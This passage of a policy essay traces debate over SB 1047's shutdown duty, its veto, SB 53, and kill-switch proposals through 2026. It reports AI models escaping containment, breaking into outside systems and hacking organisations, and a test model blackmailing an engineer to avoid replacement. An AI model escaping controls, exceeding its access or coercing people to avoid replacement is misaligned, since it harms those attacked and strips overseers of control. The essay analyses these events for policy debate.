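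The August amendments strengthened this argument by limiting the fines. If a developer skipped its safety tests but no harm had yet occurred, the Attorney General could no longer seek the main fine unless the violation created an imminent risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, called this "a big compromise" and found it "rather scary" where the harm could be catastrophic. He noted that the Attorney General could still seek an injunction before any harm occurred, though he too thought the bar was high. He slightly overstated the concession when he wrote that serious fines would follow only "large harms", since any bodily injury or property damage caused by the violation would have been enough. But he was right that an injunction was now the main legal means of acting early. Otherwise the bill relied on publicity, in the hope that having to publish a bad safety protocol would embarrass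 a company.

### Could a vague standard halt development?

On 2 August, before the final amendments, Andreessen Horowitz called shutdown and deletion "extraordinary remedies" and warned that start-ups relying on a model could suddenly lose access "if the AG orders the developer to shut down a model". Such an order would have come from a court rather than the Attorney General, but the effect on a business that lost its service would be much the same.

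The firm's better point was about the standard a judge would apply. The July version of the bill required a developer's protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that its models would not pose an unreasonable risk, and its only explanation of the phrase was that it did not mean certainty. The firm argued that courts might eventually clarify the phrase, but that the uncertainty would discourage developers until then.

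Wiener's August amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual test in negligence cases. They also listed four factors for a court to consider, including the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar companies. Supporters answered the charge of vagueness by pointing out that existing law already required developers to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz added that the obvious alternatives were worse for developers: a detailed government checklist, or liability for any harm however careful the company had been.

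In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, the policy writer Dean Ball objected that the standards were still "murky" and that courts would settle them through "an inherently unpredictable process". For example, he said users could trick nearly any existing model into giving instructions for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, depending on what a court thought "precise instructions" meant. This example made the bill sound broader than it was, because instructions alone were not a critical harm. The attack had to cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and the bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

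Ball's general worry still holds after the correction. In negligence cases, judges mostly assess an accident that has already happened, with many earlier cases to guide them. An injunction under SB 1047 might have required a judge to decide whether a company was being careless about a disaster that had never happened, using tests that experts were still inventing. The four considerations would have helped a careful developer, but the bill made them "relevant but not conclusive", so even a company with an excellent protocol could not have been sure of winning.

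The August amendments removed the old condition on injunctions, which made it easier, on paper, for a judge to stop a model before there was any harm or imminent danger. Critics could have made more of this. NetChoice (2024), a technology trade group, and seven other organisations asked Governor Newsom for a veto that month. Their letter complained about "reasonable care", uncertain thresholds and harms they considered "entirely theoretical", but did not mention injunctions.

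## The professors' letter, the veto and what followed, August 2024 to December 2026

On 7 August 2024, four professors wrote to Governor Newsom and the leaders of both houses in support of SB 1047. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had backed the bill since February. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig now joined them. Lessig had founded Creative Commons, which publishes free licences for sharing creative work, so his signature was awkward for critics who called the bill an attack on open source.

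### "The bare minimum"

*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation of this technology". The professors feared that people would use AI to attack critical infrastructure or develop weapons, and that AI agents acting without human direction would add to the danger. They said the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but saw "a real possibility" that some could emerge within years.

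The professors did not mention shutdown or court orders, although the bill before the legislature that day still named full shutdown and deletion among the orders a judge could make. The bill's most eminent supporters therefore left its most forceful provisions undefended. They instead defended the bill largely by listing what it left out. Companies would not need a licence or government permission to train or release a model, and would assess their own risks. They would also not be strictly liable, meaning liable however careful they had been. This was accurate, and probably the right emphasis for a governor worried about driving companies away.

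Some of their arguments support a shutdown duty anyway. In April the sponsors had said little about why companies might not shut models down on their own. The professors now wrote that nobody could rely on voluntary commitments when companies had "such massive incentives to do otherwise". Bengio told TIME that he worried about companies "locked in their race for market share and profit maximization". A company in such a race has a reason to keep running a model whose safety is in doubt.

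The professors also argued that the bill would not hold back innovation, because large developers had already made voluntary commitments to many of its safety measures. A law that repeats a promise adds little burden for a company that meant to keep it. But this argument did not cover shutdown, which was missing from the White House commitments that the Senate Judiciary Committee had listed.

Their comparison with aircraft and drugs could have made a stronger case for the bill. They credited safety in both industries to deliberate effort by companies and governments, and blamed self-regulation for the failures at Boeing. They could have added that regulators also stop dangerous products already in use, as the Federal Aviation Administration did when it grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes. The comparison fits less well with their praise for a bill without licences, since aircraft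 and new drugs need government approval before companies can sell them. It supports a stronger law than SB 1047, which may be why they called the bill a minimum.

The professors would have preferred federal rules, but Congress was gridlocked. The Supreme Court had also just ended *Chevron* deference, under which courts accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. These were good reasons for California to act, but they didn't justify giving its courts any particular power.

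### Hendrycks and Three Mile Island

Later that month, as the Assembly prepared to vote, Hendrycks argued in *California's Draft AI Law Would Protect More Than Just People* that the AI industry itself needed the bill, because a disaster could make the public lose trust in AI. He gave the example of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, after which regulators tightened their rules, costs rose and, by his account, nuclear power stopped expanding for 30 years. He also pointed to social media. In 2010, 67 per cent of its American users thought it mostly positive, but by the time he wrote, 64 per cent of Americans viewed it negatively.

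Hendrycks mentioned shutdown once, in a list of things companies would have to do, and did not argue for it separately. His argument supports a shutdown requirement fairly well, because stopping a model quickly might keep an accident small enough for an industry to survive. But Three Mile Island also shows the danger of relying on shutdown alone. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, and its core still partly melted afterwards because operators misread what was happening and cut the flow of cooling water.

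He also assured readers that the Attorney General could act "only in extreme cases". This overstated the limit, since the mid-August amendments had removed the condition on injunctions.

### The vote and the veto

The Senate had passed an earlier version in May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August, by 49 votes to 15 according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). The Senate accepted the changes the next day.

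While Newsom was deciding whether to sign the bill, Kohler (2024) wrote in *All Eyes on Sacramento* that supporters and opponents disagreed about whether frontier models might cause a catastrophe, whether the federal government would act in time, and whether it would be better to regulate misuse. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic, which had obtained some of the amendments it wanted, gave it measured support.

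In Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, Mark Lemley, a law professor there, was sceptical about the first premise. He thought people were confusing AI's ability to sound intelligent with real intelligence. He also said, correctly, that companies releasing open-source code could not ensure that an "off switch" would still work after others changed the code, though the bill's final text did not require them to.

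Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, a day before his deadline. In his message to the Senate, *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) accepted a surprising amount of the supporters' case. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and thought a California-only approach "may well be warranted". He objected that the bill chose which models to regulate by their cost and computing power. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". It would also apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

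Newsom did not mention shutdown or injunctions. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described the duty to be able to turn models off, but none of Newsom's stated reasons depended on it. His point about small models does apply to the court's power, which stopped at the same thresholds, but that is a reason to widen the law. His point about basic functions is weaker against a shutdown duty, because the model that drafts a harmless email may also help with a cyberattack.

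Wiener and the sponsors answered that day in the sponsors' *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Wiener mocked the complaint in the veto message that the bill both did not go far enough and went too far. This was a little unfair, because if size is a poor guide to danger, a law based on size will cover some harmless uses and miss some dangerous models. Wiener was more convincing when he said that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable" and that the veto left AI companies with no binding restrictions from American policymakers. He added that he would have welcomed the Governor's criticisms while there was still time to amend the bill.

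Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto a dangerous gamble because catastrophic threats "may materialize quickly". That is one of the better reasons to have a way to shut a model down ready in advance, but neither he nor anyone else in the release made that argument. The only mention of a shutdown came from Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, who feared that AI might shut down the power grid.

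### From a duty to a disclosure

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier AI. Fei-Fei Li, who had criticized SB 1047's kill switch that summer, was one of its three leaders. The group reported in June 2025, and Wiener wrote its main recommendations into a new bill, SB 53. Its sponsors were Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which had sponsored SB 1047, was not a sponsor of the new bill.

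SB 53 was mainly about transparency. It would require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents, but not to meet any particular safety standard. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) set out an amendment, which Wiener accepted, that restored a weaker shutdown provision. A developer would have to disclose "whether" it could promptly shut down the copies of its models that it owned and controlled. The committee stressed that, unlike SB 1047, the bill would not require the developer to have that ability.

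A company could therefore have complied by publishing a statement that it had no switch. The disclosure might still have done some good, since few companies would want to admit this to their customers or the Attorney General. The requirement would not have applied to open-weight models.

Even this modest requirement seems to have disappeared before Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Under the law, large developers must describe how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but it does not single out shutdown. *What They Are Saying*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, did not list shutdown among the bill's duties and presented SB 53 as a way to "codify" the companies' voluntary commitments. That approach may explain the omission, because codifying existing promises would not create a shutdown duty if the companies had never promised one.

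The new law also left out most of the powers SB 1047 would have given courts. The Attorney General can sue for civil penalties, but the law specifically provides for injunctions only to protect whistleblowers. A judge can order a company to stop punishing an employee who warned about a dangerous model, but the law has no matching provision for stopping the model. The Attorney General might instead use California's general unfair competition law, which allows injunctions against unlawful business practices. If a company had published a plan to shut a model down and then ignored it, a court could perhaps order it to follow the plan, but this power is much less certain than the one in SB 1047.

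New York's legislature initially kept more of SB 1047's approach. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which it passed in June 2025, set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. That version also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and let the Attorney General seek injunctions, but it did not require a shutdown switch. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53, with lower fines and more emphasis on disclosure.

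### The professors' forecast

The four professors had written that striking out the bill's basic measures would be a "historic mistake" that would become more evident within a year, once companies released more capable models. By August 2025 there was some evidence for this. The Assembly committee quoted OpenAI's warning that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Google had reported that later versions of one of its models might soon be able to help significantly with serious cyberattacks. In a test by Anthropic, a model facing replacement blackmailed the engineer in charge.

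These warnings came from laboratories, and the blackmail took place in an invented scenario. The professors had been right about where AI was heading, but no catastrophe had occurred and nobody had needed a court to stop a model. Supporters could argue that the veto looked worse than it had at the time, while opponents could reply that California had managed without the bill.

By then, the supporters were asking for less. Russell endorsed SB 53 and repeated the letter's line that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops. Bengio had led the International AI Safety Report, which warned that waiting for stronger evidence could "make mitigation impossible". That is a good argument for preparing in advance to stop a model, but SB 53 left such preparation to the companies.

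The stronger evidence came in 2026. In July, several OpenAI models got around their controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and announced new procedures. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes them. Staff would have 30 minutes after an alert to confirm that it was a false alarm. If they could not, they would have to pause the training run or test immediately.

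### Two and a half hours

On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model found a gap in the network filtering that should have kept it offline, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports the incident from OpenAI's own account. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, five times the limit OpenAI had announced in August.

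TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI then paused training, evaluations and any use of its most capable models with tools, not only the one run. OpenAI also abandoned training the model involved and planned a fresh run. Separately, it delayed the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quoted the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

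OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, dated the pause from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI had meanwhile built a central system for stopping jobs, which it described in *Control Room*. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI designed it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if Control Room itself goes down.

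The 35 seconds start when someone decides to stop the job, so they exclude the time needed to notice a problem and make that decision. The improvement could still be large. If staff had used such a system as soon as they acknowledged the September alert, the run would have ended less than 16 minutes after the model's first question got through. OpenAI describes Control Room as a tool for its research infrastructure, which may not include the copies that serve its customers. SB 1047's duty would have covered those copies too.

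### With or without a law

Supporters of SB 1047 can take these events as good evidence for a shutdown duty. A leading company believed it had an automatic stop and learned during a real incident that the stop did not work. Within about two months it had a much faster one, so the duty does not look impractical. OpenAI, which had opposed the bill, also wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though it did not specify that a government should impose the requirement.

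Opponents can reply that OpenAI stopped the run, published an embarrassing report, halted its most advanced training and built a better switch, all without a shutdown law. They could add that SB 1047 might not have prevented the failure, because it did not define "promptly" or expressly require a trial run. Since staff could stop the run by hand, OpenAI might well have met the bill's shutdown duty on the day its automatic stop failed.

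The bill's requirement that companies follow their own protocols would probably have mattered more. If OpenAI had put its 30-minute rule in its protocol, missing the limit would have been a violation, and the Attorney General could have asked a judge to keep the training paused until the switch worked. Instead, OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when to resume. It seems to have decided responsibly, but only after its models had got out, and under heavy pressure from politicians and the press.

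Companies may disagree about whether a pause is needed. When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By late September, TechSpot had reported Anthropic's admission that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations. Rivals that agree to slow down together also risk legal action. TechSpot reported that calls by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI for slower development had already helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit. A shutdown duty that applied to every large developer would not depend on such an agreement.

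On balance, the events of 2026 favour the supporters, though by less than the headlines suggest. They show that a company can build a fast shutdown switch but may not find out whether it works until it needs it. They give less support to the case for court orders, because OpenAI stopped without one. The reported incidents also fell far short of a critical harm as SB 1047 defined it.

### The kill switch returns

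Newsom had changed his position by then. On 18 September 2026, two days before the OpenAI incident, he signed an executive order that, according to Stan, instructed officials to push for a kill switch on frontier models and to test it regularly. The order seems to have been stricter about testing than the bill he had vetoed. It is probably the best evidence for the professors' forecast, although it came two years after their letter.

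In Congress, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, said that developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down". This requirement resembles the one in SB 1047. The federal bill goes further because the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported. Under SB 1047, the state would have had to persuade a judge to order one.

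An official could issue an order much faster than a court could issue an injunction, which matters if a model is already doing damage. Such orders would also give one department a great deal of power over private companies. Senator John Kennedy's rival AI Emergency Button Act would leave control of the switch with the companies, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September.

Critics also repeated earlier practical objections. Stan, citing Bloomberg, noted that a large model may be spread over data centres around the world, some outside its developer's control, and that engineers design such sites to keep running when one part fails. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complained that it remained "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. By August 2024, SB 1047 was reasonably clear on the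 first two points but largely left the third to the developer's own protocol.

In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass the shutdown powers before its session ended.
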